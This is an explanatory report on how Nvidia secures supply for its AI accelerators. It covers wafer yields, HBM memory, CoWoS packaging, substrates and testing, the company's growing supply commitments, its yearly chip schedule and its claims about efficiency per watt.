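# Nvidia and Jensen Huang on the supply limits of AI chips

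## What does it take to make an AI accelerator, and where can supply run short?

Nvidia is an American company, founded in 1993, that designs the processors on which AI companies train and run most large models. It began with graphics chips for personal computers and still calls its processors graphics processing units, or GPUs, but its main business is now AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Data-center products brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, as Nvidia (2026) reported to the US securities regulator. The company has no chip factories, so it pays other firms, most of them in Asia, to make the chips, join them to memory, test them and build them into machines.

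Since 2023 Nvidia's executives have said that these firms cannot make enough. Nvidia is "supply-constrained", meaning it could sell more than its suppliers can produce, so supply rather than demand limits its revenue. The shortage can arise at any step of a long chain, which is easiest to see by following one product. Blackwell, the GPU generation that Nvidia announced in March 2024, is a good example because it still made up most of the company's system shipments in mid-2026, although its successor, Vera Rubin, has since begun to ship.

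### From a design to a running machine

Debora Shoquist, who runs operations at Nvidia, describes her job as turning designs into physical products. In Nvidia's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), she compares it to matchmaking. A supplier needs technical skill, enough money to expand, and the willingness to make something nobody has made before. If one of these is missing, Nvidia sometimes has to invest in the supplier.

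Nvidia's most important supplier is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes the chips on silicon discs called wafers, each holding many chips. Its machines print the circuits by shining ultraviolet light through patterned plates called masks. A chip as complex as Blackwell goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, which can take months, according to CTech's *Jensen Huang*, a report on Nvidia's November 2024 results.

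Some chips on every wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large chips. At a yield of 90% the factory gets 54 good ones, and at 60% it gets 36, from the same materials and machine time. In 2024, a design flaw lowered the yield of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the company had to change the masks. Analysts told CTech that the repair had apparently taken time and cost Nvidia money.

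Each Blackwell GPU contains two of these bare silicon chips, called dies. Each die is about as large as a printing machine can make in a single exposure. Nvidia could not simply design a bigger die, so it joined two closely enough for software to treat them as one processor.

Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit around the two dies. To run a model, the processor has to read its parameters from memory over and over, and ordinary memory chips elsewhere on the circuit board have too few connections to keep up. HBM makers stack memory chips and run thousands of tiny vertical wires through each stack, which goes right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026) pictures the HBM that SK Hynix displayed inside an upgraded Blackwell unit at a Taipei trade fair in June 2026.

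HBM competes for factory space with the memory in phones and laptops, because both start as the same kind of chip on the same kind of wafer. Vertical wires and extra circuitry take up area on the chips in an HBM stack, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM uses about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. At that ratio, a maker that switches wafers to HBM gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. When ordinary memory becomes scarce, its price rises, and makers have less reason to switch more wafers to HBM.

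Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory. Nvidia uses TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with far denser wiring than a circuit board, and then mounts the assembly on a base.

In CoWoS-S, the older version, the interposer is a single sheet of silicon. Silicon carries very fine wiring, but a large sheet is expensive, awkward to print and easy to crack, which limits the size of the package. CoWoS-L has a cheaper interposer made mostly of organic material, with small silicon bridges only where two chips need dense connections. TSMC can make this interposer larger, which suits a big package like Blackwell, with its two dies and eight memory stacks. Assembly is more intricate, though, because each bridge has to line up with the chips above it.

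A factory that can package chips with CoWoS-S therefore can't necessarily package Blackwell. In January 2025 Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia was cutting its CoWoS-S orders with TSMC. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that the company was moving to CoWoS-L and would convert the older capacity, according to the Taipei Times. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, would stay on CoWoS-S. If Huang's account was right, the cut in CoWoS-S orders was part of an overall increase in packaging.

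The package sits on a substrate, a small, many-layered board that spreads the package's tiny contacts out to the wider spacing of a circuit board. Bigger packages need bigger substrates with more layers, and only a handful of firms, among them IBIDEN in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan, can make the best ones. Specialist companies such as Taiwan's King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) then test the chips. Testing needs its own machines and floor space, and it matters more as packages grow, because one faulty part can waste everything attached to it.

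Finished GPUs go to server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build them into racks. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and cannot work without the cable cartridge that links them, which the American firm Amphenol makes. Shoquist calls the cartridge the most complex connector assembly in Amphenol's history. It has 1,500 small cable legs and a permitted defect rate below one in a million, and Amphenol built more than a hundred automated lines to produce it.

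Last, the customer needs land, electricity and an empty building to house the rack, which the industry calls "land, power and shell". Electricity is the hardest of these to get in many places, and customers without it may delay buying.

### The scarcest input sets output

A GPU needs its parts in fixed proportions. Nobody can replace a missing memory stack with a spare die, so the number of finished units equals the smallest of the supplies:

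output = min(dies, memory, packaging, substrates, testing, …), with each counted in GPUs' worth.

In a hypothetical quarter, suppliers can provide dies for 100 GPUs, memory for 80 and packaging for 60, so Nvidia gets 60 GPUs. If TSMC doubles its wafer output, Nvidia still gets 60, and more dies go unused. If packaging rises to 90, output rises to 80, because memory is now the limit. If the memory makers then expand to 120, output rises only to 90, because packaging is the limit again.

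Something like this seems to have happened to Nvidia. In late 2024, both the press and analysts named packaging as the bottleneck. By January 2025, Huang said advanced packaging capacity was "probably four times" what it had been less than two years earlier, but it was still short because demand had grown too. In July 2026, *Nvidia shrugs off HBM shortage, bets on AI infrastructure* (Liang, 2026) reported that the company played down the memory shortage. Three months later, *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) listed substrates, packaging and testing as the priorities for both Nvidia and its rival AMD. Shoquist said "We need wafers like we need air" when she was asked in November what she protects first.

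This is a record of what people talked about, and no one has published a measurement of each stage's spare capacity, so it doesn't show that packaging stopped being a limit when memory became one. In June 2026, the Taipei Times quoted Huang as saying that "capacity is tight all over the supply chain". When several inputs limit production at nearly the same level, expanding any one of them achieves almost nothing, and Nvidia has to expand them together. It set out to do roughly that in October 2026. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the company as reserving capacity at nearly every stage.

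The rule also applies most strictly over short periods. Given a few months, a supplier can run down stocks, raise its yield, convert a production line as TSMC did with CoWoS-S, or outsource work. Industry sources told Taiwan's Central News Agency in early 2025 that TSMC had outsourced some CoWoS work to Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a packaging firm. Larger increases in output need new buildings and machines.

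### How long new capacity takes

Nvidia's agreements from the second half of 2026 include dates for several stages. 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the plans Nvidia announced in October. Nvidia added more in a November 17 release, and Supply Chain Market's reprint, *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), includes the packaging terms.

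| Stage | Supplier and place | Planned date for added output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | KYEC, United States | Volume production from April 2027 | 张 |
| Substrates | Unimicron, Taiwan | From the second quarter of 2027, full output by mid-2028 | 张 |
| Substrates | IBIDEN, Japan | Ramp from the first quarter of 2028 | 张 |
| Substrates | Kinsus, Taiwan | Production from the second half of 2027, added capacity in the third quarter of 2028 | Nvidia |
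| Packaging (interposers) | Amkor, South Korea | Growth of more than 300% by the end of 2028 | 张 |
| Packaging | SPIL, Taiwan | By mid-2029 | Supply Chain Market |
| Data center | SB Energy, Ohio | First of nine data centers in fiscal 2029 | Nvidia |

Measured from the announcements, the planned wait is about six months for testing, one to two years for most of the substrates, and two years or more for packaging. The first data center at the Ohio site should open 18 to 29 months after Nvidia signed guarantees for the site in August 2026. These targets probably understate the full time, since suppliers plan and sometimes start building before the press release. Smaller increases can come sooner. For instance, Samsung Electro-Mechanics can immediately supply some extra substrates from its existing Korean plants.

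The agreements set no dates for new wafer or memory factories, which usually take two to three years to build and then more time to reach full output.

Nvidia has no factories of its own, so it has to plan backwards from these dates. If it wants more packages in 2029, someone has to pay for the production lines in 2026 or 2027, and a supplier that doubts the demand will want Nvidia to share the risk. KYEC is getting a $1.1 billion prepayment for its American test site. Nvidia also brings out a new data-center platform or major upgrade every year, which means much of the capacity it is reserving will go to products it has not yet released, for customers who have not yet paid.

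Nvidia has therefore been planning further ahead. In February 2026 it said in its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* that it had secured inventory and capacity "beyond the next several quarters". By August it was writing about demand over the next several years, and its supply commitments (promises to buy parts and capacity in future) had reached $279 billion.

Nvidia warned investors that, having ordered ahead, it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand is lower than it expects. In the first half of the same fiscal year, it took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase obligations on the H200, an older GPU that it had hoped to sell in China. The charge was tiny next to revenue of $177.8 billion, but a larger surplus would lead to a larger charge in the same way.

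### Who describes the shortage, and in whose interest

Most of what outsiders know about these limits comes from Huang and Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer. Huang co-founded Nvidia, has led it ever since and is its largest individual shareholder. Kress supplies most of the figures, in written commentary and on quarterly calls. When they speak to investors, securities law penalizes false statements of fact but gives companies much more room in forecasts. Nvidia lists Huang's X account among the channels it may use to disclose material information.

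Suppliers listen to Nvidia because its plans determine whether a new plant will be profitable. Investors also listen, since they treat the company as a gauge of the whole AI boom. Before it reported results in November 2025, they feared that even slightly disappointing figures could start a wider fall in AI shares, according to Bank of Scotland's *Nvidia ‘delivered the goods and then some’ in bullish Q3 earnings*.

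Nvidia benefits when people believe that demand exceeds supply. If they expect a queue, customers order earlier and suppliers are more willing to build. Investors also find slow growth much less worrying when the explanation is a shortage rather than a lack of buyers. In November 2024, for example, Nvidia forecast its slowest revenue growth in seven quarters, and its shares fell 2.5% after hours. Its executives cited limited supply, and Huang told Reuters that "there's a limit to how fast you can ramp".

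Huang's comments on supply are also partly a sales pitch. Fortune (2026) reported that he said "Compute is revenues" in February 2026, meaning that a customer without enough accelerators cannot produce tokens, the small units of text or other data that models generate, and so cannot grow.

The shortage may still be real. Nvidia has put a great deal of its own money behind the claim, which would be foolish if it privately expected weak demand. But this spending is better evidence that Nvidia expects high demand in 2028 than of how large the gap between supply and demand is today. Customers waiting for chips may also order more than they need, so even an accurate count of orders could overstate demand. Martin (2026) argues in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia adds to the shortages it describes by using its financial strength to help turn demand from AI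 labs into sales.

To check these statements against Nvidia's results, readers also need to know that its fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026, so the $215.9 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for it came almost entirely from sales in calendar 2025. Fiscal 2027 ends on January 31, 2027. Its second quarter ended on July 26, 2026, although Martin says it ended in June. A forecast for "next year" may refer to either the fiscal or the calendar year.

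Fiscal 2027 also has 53 weeks instead of 52. The fourth quarter will last 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so if weekly sales stayed the same, its revenue would be nearly 8% higher than the third quarter's.

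## What has Nvidia said about packaging and memory shortages, and what has it done?

From 2023 until early 2025, Nvidia's executives mostly blamed the shortage on packaging. They mentioned wafers more often in late 2025, and by August 2026 they complained mainly about memory.

### Packaging, 2023 to early 2025

On May 24, 2023, Nvidia surprised Wall Street by forecasting a jump in sales. Kress told analysts on the earnings call that the company had bought substantially more supply for the second half of the year, but she did not name a scarce part. On the next call, in August, she said Nvidia had approved additional capacity and suppliers for CoWoS packaging, and she expected supply to rise every quarter through the following year.

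TSMC was blunter than Nvidia about the shortage. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2023 that CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight, that TSMC would roughly double it, and that the shortage would probably ease toward the end of 2024. In September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of customer demand and needed about a year and a half to catch up. By July 2024, Wei hoped supply would match demand in 2025 or 2026.

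On Nvidia's February 2024 call, Kress said the supply of Hopper GPUs was improving but the next generation would be supply-constrained. In May she said demand for Blackwell and for the H200, a late Hopper model, was well ahead of supply and might stay that way into 2025. In November she said she expected Blackwell to be in short supply for several quarters of fiscal 2026.

None of this contradicts her promise of August 2023. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose from $10.3 billion in the quarter ending July 2023 to $30.8 billion in the quarter ending October 2024, so its suppliers were clearly delivering far more. TSMC's forecasts that the shortage would ease were wrong because demand grew faster than TSMC could add capacity.

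Huang responded to the reports of cut orders in January 2025, at the opening of a SPIL packaging plant in Taichung. The analyst Kuo Ming-chi had just written that Nvidia's shift to CoWoS-L would affect suppliers, and the Taipei Times noted that local media thought TSMC's revenue could fall. Huang estimated offhand that packaging capacity had roughly quadrupled in under two years, but it isn't clear whether he meant TSMC's capacity, Nvidia's share of it or the whole industry's. His estimate roughly matches the pace TSMC had described, with capacity doubling each year.

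### From wafers to memory

On November 8, 2025, Huang attended TSMC's sports day in Hsinchu. Wei told reporters that Huang had asked for more wafers, but Wei would not say how many. According to Reuters, Huang said Nvidia needed them for processors, networking chips and switches as well as GPUs. Asked about memory, he praised SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which he said had added a great deal of capacity for Nvidia, but he conceded that a business growing so fast would run short of different things.

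Eleven days later, Nvidia reported its quarterly results. In the press release, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out", referring to GPUs that cloud companies already owned and had rented out, not to a shortage of parts. On the call, management acknowledged that electricity, financing, memory and chip manufacturing were constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift, a software company. In response, Nvidia had increased its supply commitments by 63% and its inventory by 32% in three months, according to Kress's figures, as recorded by the investment site Alpha Spread.

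At the end of January 2026, after a dinner with suppliers in Taipei, Huang said that TSMC would have to work very hard that year because he needed a lot of wafers. He thought Nvidia's demand could lead TSMC to more than double its capacity over ten years. Doubling in a decade takes growth of about 7% a year, and Nvidia's revenue was growing at more than ten times that rate. If Huang was right about TSMC, Nvidia could keep growing quickly only by taking a larger share of TSMC's wafers or by earning more from each one.

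In July 2026, Nvidia was still playing down the HBM shortage, Liang reported, but on its August 26 earnings call it described memory as its biggest supply constraint. Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027. She also acknowledged that the AI buildout was causing much of the scarcity. Huang described a wider problem, saying of the suppliers, "Everybody is really running flat out," in remarks that Martin quotes.

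Huang was the more reassuring of the two about memory, at least in November 2025, but by August 2026 both were describing a shortage. The July and August messages may be compatible, because a company can have contracts for all the HBM in its production plan and still lack the memory to build everything its customers want. Nvidia also buys other kinds of memory, including a low-power type for its Vera processors that is related to the memory in phones. A contract that guarantees a quantity doesn't necessarily fix the price.

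The price problem seems to have affected Nvidia's results by November 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.9% in the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia forecast 71% to 72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that drop would reduce gross profit by roughly $4 billion to $5 billion. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following fiscal year. How much of the drop comes from memory is not public, and a new product's early production costs could explain some of it.

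### How Nvidia secures supply

In its annual reports, Nvidia lists several ways it prepares for shortages. It places orders it cannot cancel, and does so earlier than it used to. It also pays deposits, sometimes pays more than the normal price, and increasingly helps pay for factories.

These methods address the supplier's risk of building capacity that goes unused. Suppose a packaging company is considering a $1 billion production line that breaks even if customers use 70% of it. The company would lose money if AI spending fell before the line opened, so it may build a smaller line or wait. A non-cancellable order from Nvidia for 70% of the output removes most of that risk. A deposit also gives the supplier cash before it has made anything, so it can borrow less. Nvidia usually recovers a deposit through later deliveries, but the money is tied up until then, and Nvidia could lose it if the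 supplier fails. Nvidia doesn't get a premium back, and paying one can get its order filled sooner without adding any capacity.

Memory makers have good reason to want guaranteed orders. They expanded during the pandemic boom, then lost billions of dollars in 2023 after prices collapsed. A multiyear order from Nvidia could persuade them to expand again, though Nvidia takes on the risk that demand falls.

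Nvidia has to ration its limited supply. Huang has said it does this mainly by order date, not by raising prices for the most desperate customers, according to a Web Directions summary of an interview about what it calls Nvidia's "supply chain moat". The company makes adjustments for customers whose data centers aren't ready.

### What the commitments add up to

Nvidia's supply commitments were about 80 times as large in October 2026 as in January 2023. The totals below come from the company's filings and financial commentary. The last column shows each total divided by revenue for the quarter that had just ended.

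| Date | Supply commitments | Quarterly revenue | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $4.9 billion | $6.1 billion | 0.8 |
| January 2024 | $16.1 billion | $22.1 billion | 0.7 |
| January 2025 | $30.8 billion | $39.3 billion | 0.8 |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
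| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

For nearly three years, Nvidia's supply commitments grew in line with its business and stayed slightly below one quarter's revenue. In the year after October 2025, revenue doubled and commitments rose nearly eightfold, as Nvidia began ordering more than the parts for products it was about to ship.

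Memory accounts for much of the increase in Nvidia's supply commitments. The July 2026 total came mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026) in the Yonhap report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a memory figure of $160 billion, which would make memory 57% of the total. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more memory. If a contract's price doubles, the commitment doubles even though Nvidia gets no extra chips, so the growth in dollars may overstate the growth in supply by an unknown amount.

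Larger published totals measure something else. Shilov gives $540 billion for October 2026, which includes promises to customers as well as suppliers. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave an earlier figure of $530 billion for July. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as the gross value of guarantees that don't appear on Nvidia's balance sheet, including $36 billion of minimum payments that support companies renting out GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* also put the rise in supply commitments at nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars in one quarter. The rise from $119 billion to $279 billion is $160 billion, so the Tom's Hardware figure probably includes more than supply commitments.

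### The agreements of late 2026

The deals Nvidia has publicized most are small compared with these sums. Amkor, an American packaging company, will get nearly $3 billion under agreements announced in July and October 2026, which is less than 1% of $390 billion. The agreements cover plants in Arizona and South Korea and include prepayments. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the July agreement also included joint development of packaging and testing methods.

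SPIL's deal is broader. Nvidia is providing what it calls multibillion-dollar funding for new lines in Taiwan that will make interposers, add the tiny solder bumps that connect chips, assemble the packages and test them. One company could then handle most of the process, which should leave fewer points where a package can be delayed. Under the October plans, SPIL will also have 15 times as much capacity by mid-2027 for optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel between machines over fiber.

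Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a sister company of the memory maker, took a quicker route, amending an existing contract to increase output from its factories in Sejong and Busan. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* that Nvidia may give those factories further financial support. The amended contract also covers ceramic capacitors, small parts that keep a processor's power supply steady.

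Most of the new packaging and substrate capacity arrives in 2028 and 2029, so these deals can do little to ease the shortage Kress described for 2027. However, Nvidia expects its suppliers to double testing capacity between 2026 and 2027.

The substrate target also looks modest. Nvidia's suppliers plan to reach 2.5 times their current capacity in three years, or about 36% growth a year. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow at roughly twice that rate next year. Revenue can grow faster than substrate capacity for a while if Nvidia charges more per package or sells more of other products. Otherwise, substrates could easily become the next bottleneck.

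Nvidia's November announcement included no memory maker, although memory was the shortage Kress had stressed in August. It listed TSMC as a partner but gave no figure for added wafer or CoWoS capacity. So outsiders have a very large dollar total for the two inputs that matter most, but almost no information about quantities or dates.

### More supply, or a larger share of it?

Nvidia's critics can point to the terms of its deals. Kinsus and SPIL are dedicating capacity to Nvidia, so rivals can't use it even if they would pay more. Wang reported that AMD is also looking for substrates, packaging and testing. The supply of memory is close to fixed until new factories open, so a company that contracts for more of it leaves less for everyone else. This is part of Martin's argument that Nvidia contributes to the shortage. A director at a firm that installs these systems told him that corporate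 customers might wait eight to 12 months for machines.

Nvidia can reply that many of these production lines wouldn't exist without its money. Kevin Engel, Amkor's chief executive, said the agreements support investments in both countries and will serve several generations of AI platforms. If Amkor would otherwise have built less, Nvidia's rivals lose nothing, and they may gain if Nvidia moves some of its orders off the TSMC lines they share. Suppliers also learn from making difficult new parts, and some of that knowledge should eventually help their other customers.

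Both arguments are probably right, but for different years. Through 2027 Nvidia's memory contracts must mostly redistribute supply, because a memory factory ordered in 2026 can't produce much before 2028 or 2029. The packaging and substrate deals are more likely to expand supply, since they pay for identifiable new production lines. But nobody outside these companies knows how much the suppliers would have built without Nvidia's help. With demand and prices this high, they might have built a lot.

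When Nvidia signs huge memory contracts in a tight market, it helps push up the price Nvidia itself will pay on its next contracts.

### Does supply depend on Huang?

Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. Kress ran the company in between. Huang's absence mattered to customers and suppliers because he had handled many of the most important supply relationships himself. Parekh writes that Huang locked up the world's memory and chip supply "CEO to CEO".

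SemiAnalysis published the strongest version of this worry on the day Huang left. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that Nvidia "was never built for him not to be there". About 60 people reported directly to him, he made the big decisions, and few of his deputies had a chance to become known outside the company. They consider two likely successors, Ian Buck, who runs the data-center business, and Jonah Alben, who leads GPU engineering. They think highly of both but doubt that either could match Huang's "supply chain mastery".

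They also describe a company that keeps changing its designs until late in development. A former executive told them that the GB200, a Blackwell product, came together uncomfortably close to its launch. Late changes may force suppliers to rebuild tools or throw away parts. It seems plausible that suppliers accepted this partly because Huang could personally promise to make it worth their while, but this is an inference. SemiAnalysis was predicting what would happen without him and had no experience of Nvidia under anyone else to draw on.

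Kress gave a different account on the November 17 earnings call, saying that the supply agreements extended through the end of the decade and that customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us". She added that TSMC's leaders were visiting Nvidia's offices that week. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, found this convincing for the short term. He noted that the quarter's results weren't conclusive because the quarter had closed before Huang left, and he put more weight on Nvidia's decision to raise its forecast.

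Kress had reason to sound calm, but her point about contracts is strong. Suppliers signed with Nvidia, not Huang, and a memory maker that has taken deposits can't back out just because the chief executive has changed. Shoquist's operations staff, who deal with the suppliers day to day, were also still there. Personal trust matters more when there is no contract yet, such as when Nvidia wants a supplier to build for 2030 or needs an urgent favor after a production problem. Nvidia announced the Kinsus and SPIL agreements while Huang was away, but the companies had almost certainly negotiated them before he left. He returned before Nvidia had to win the next round of agreements without him.

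## Do yearly chip generations and better efficiency answer the limit on electricity?

Even if Nvidia gets all the packaging and memory it has ordered, its customers can't use the GPUs without electricity. Huang's main answer is to release a better system every year that does more computing per watt. This helps the owner of a site with a fixed power supply, though usually by less than Nvidia's headline figures. It has not stopped the industry's total power use from rising quickly.

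### The yearly schedule

Nvidia used to release a new data-center architecture about every two years, with Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. On the May 2024 earnings call, Huang said the company was now on "a one-year rhythm". At a Taipei trade fair in June he named Blackwell Ultra for 2025, Rubin for 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027, and in March 2025 he added Feynman for 2028. He said he published the plan so early because customers have to arrange land and power two or three years ahead.

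| Platform | Nvidia's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Production ramp in the quarter ending October 2024 | Ramp in the quarter ending January 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | Released by August 2025 |
| Vera Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Shipped in the quarter ending October 25, 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Feynman | 2028 | Not yet due |

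Blackwell was about a quarter late, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, dates its main ramp-up to early and mid-2025. Blackwell Ultra was on time, as was Vera Rubin, which pairs Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera general-purpose processors. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, had the first rack working in early June 2026, and Nvidia announced in November that the 72-GPU rack had shipped.

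Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov. Nvidia called it the fastest product ramp in its history, but Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, noted that the company gave no unit count or average price. Nvidia had said the same of Blackwell, which earned $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025. Rubin's first-quarter revenue was nearly twice that, but it made up about 19% of data-center revenue, compared with 31% for Blackwell in its first big quarter.

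### What the pace costs in supply

Blackwell is the clearest case of a new design holding back supply. In August 2024, Nvidia announced a mask change to correct a flaw in the chip's design and moved the production ramp to the quarter ending in January 2025. Huang said in October that the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault". He added that Nvidia had designed seven new chips for the system and had to bring them all into production at once.

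Packaging added to the difficulty because CoWoS-L, which uses small silicon bridges, was new at this scale and had lower early yields than CoWoS-S. Analysts reported in 2024 that the dies, bridges, interposer and substrate expanded by different amounts when heated, which could warp the package and break its connections.

Low packaging yields also waste good memory. If the yield falls from 90% to 70%, every 100 Blackwell packages produce 20 fewer working GPUs, and the extra failures destroy 160 stacks of HBM.

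With yearly releases, Nvidia spends more of its time in this early phase. Suppose the packaging yield climbs steadily from 70% to 90% in a product's first six months and then stays there. With equal production every month, the average yield is 87.5% over a two-year life and 85% over a one-year life. The shorter life therefore reduces output by about 3%, which is small compared with the growth in demand. A serious flaw that delays a product by three months is much worse, because it takes away a quarter of a one-year product's time as the newest system. Nvidia got through the Blackwell delay by selling more Hopper GPUs.

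Growth in the computing power sold may also slow between chip generations. Epoch AI found some signs of such a slowdown in 2026, but the evidence was not statistically significant. The group thought a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips might explain it.

Nvidia reduces the risk by not changing everything each year. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, written by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) for SemiAnalysis, describes Rubin as a fairly small change from Blackwell. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, whereas engineers had to write new ones for the move from Hopper to Blackwell. The rack design also carries over. The copper connections in the first Blackwell racks were often unreliable, but Nvidia has since fixed many of the problems and removed the cables from Rubin's computing trays. Ibarra and colleagues therefore expected Rubin's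 production to ramp up faster than Blackwell's.

Feynman, due in 2028, will be a bigger change. It is a new architecture with chips stacked on top of one another, and many kernels will need rewriting. So although Nvidia has met its yearly schedule for the past two years, the hardest test will probably come in 2028.

### The AI factory argument

Huang calls a data center that runs AI models an "AI factory", because its product is tokens. A site gets a fixed amount of power, and getting more can take years, so he argues that its revenue depends on how many tokens it produces per joule of energy. Nvidia wrote in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) that at a power-limited site "throughput per megawatt determines AI factory revenue". (A watt is one joule per second.) If the newest system produces the most tokens per joule, it can be worth buying even at a much higher price. Huang went further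 in 2024, when he said that rivals' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free.

As a formula:

yearly revenue = IT power × tokens per joule × seconds in a year × price per token

IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment, after cooling and electrical losses. A hypothetical site that draws 1,000 MW and uses 200 MW for cooling and losses has 800 MW of IT power, or 800 million joules per second. At 1 token per joule, it can produce 800 million tokens per second, or about 25,000 trillion a year. At $1 per million tokens, that comes to about $25 billion a year if the site is always fully used, and about $15 billion if it is 60% used.

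If new systems produce 2 tokens per joule and the token price holds, revenue at full use rises to $50 billion. Huang said in August 2025 that a gigawatt-sized AI factory costs $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. Spread over five years, that $35 billion is $7 billion a year. Even if Nvidia doubled its price, the owner would pay an extra $7 billion a year to earn an extra $25 billion.

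But the price per token may fall, since competitors can buy the same systems and the price of a given level of model ability has fallen very fast since 2023. If the price per token halves, the upgraded site earns $25 billion, the same as before the upgrade, while a site that keeps its old systems earns only $12.5 billion. Huang's argument is therefore a good reason for owners to keep up with their competitors, but a much weaker reason to expect revenue to grow in line with efficiency.

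The argument also assumes that power is the scarcest input. An owner with spare power and too few GPUs should keep every old one running. Huang joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". But in November 2025 Kress said that A100 GPUs, a pre-Hopper model Nvidia had shipped six years earlier, were still fully in use. Their owners evidently found it more worthwhile to keep running them than to free up the power.

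The efficiency argument doesn't favor Nvidia if another company makes a more efficient chip. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's first chip, designed with Broadcom, beat Nvidia's Blackwell on work per watt and came close to its Rubin on cost per token. SemiAnalysis had checked the results in its lab.

### How large are the efficiency gains?

Nvidia's efficiency figures depend heavily on the test. In Nvidia's tests, GB300, its Blackwell Ultra rack, produced up to 40 times as many tokens per megawatt as servers built around the H200, a Hopper GPU, on one model with requests of fixed length. On recorded coding sessions by AI agents, the gain was up to 15 times with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times with the larger model Kimi K3. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports gains over Hopper of up to 10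 times on another model and up to 20 times on a fourth.

The longer trend is much slower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the number of calculations leading chips could do per joule doubled about every two years. It used the same 16-bit number format throughout and measured chips, not whole systems running models.

Number formats explain part of the difference. A 4-bit number takes half as much memory as an 8-bit one, so the processor moves less data and uses less energy. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's independent benchmark, InferenceX, as continuous tests across hundreds of chips. According to a summary on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, the benchmark's throughput gains of up to about 100 times come from comparing Blackwell racks using 4-bit numbers with Hopper GPUs using 8-bit ones.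 The saving is real if the model still answers well, but few bits are left to remove. Rubin has a 3-bit format for a model's parameters. It can also skip half of certain intermediate values, though Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia has published no accuracy data for this.

Another part of the gain comes from linking more GPUs in one rack. The H200 servers in Nvidia's tests have eight GPUs, while GB300 links 72. GPUs running a large model together constantly exchange data, and the fast links inside a 72-GPU rack greatly reduce the time they spend waiting. Customers benefit from this as much as from a better chip. But Vera Rubin's rack also has 72 GPUs, so it won't bring a similar increase in the number of linked GPUs.

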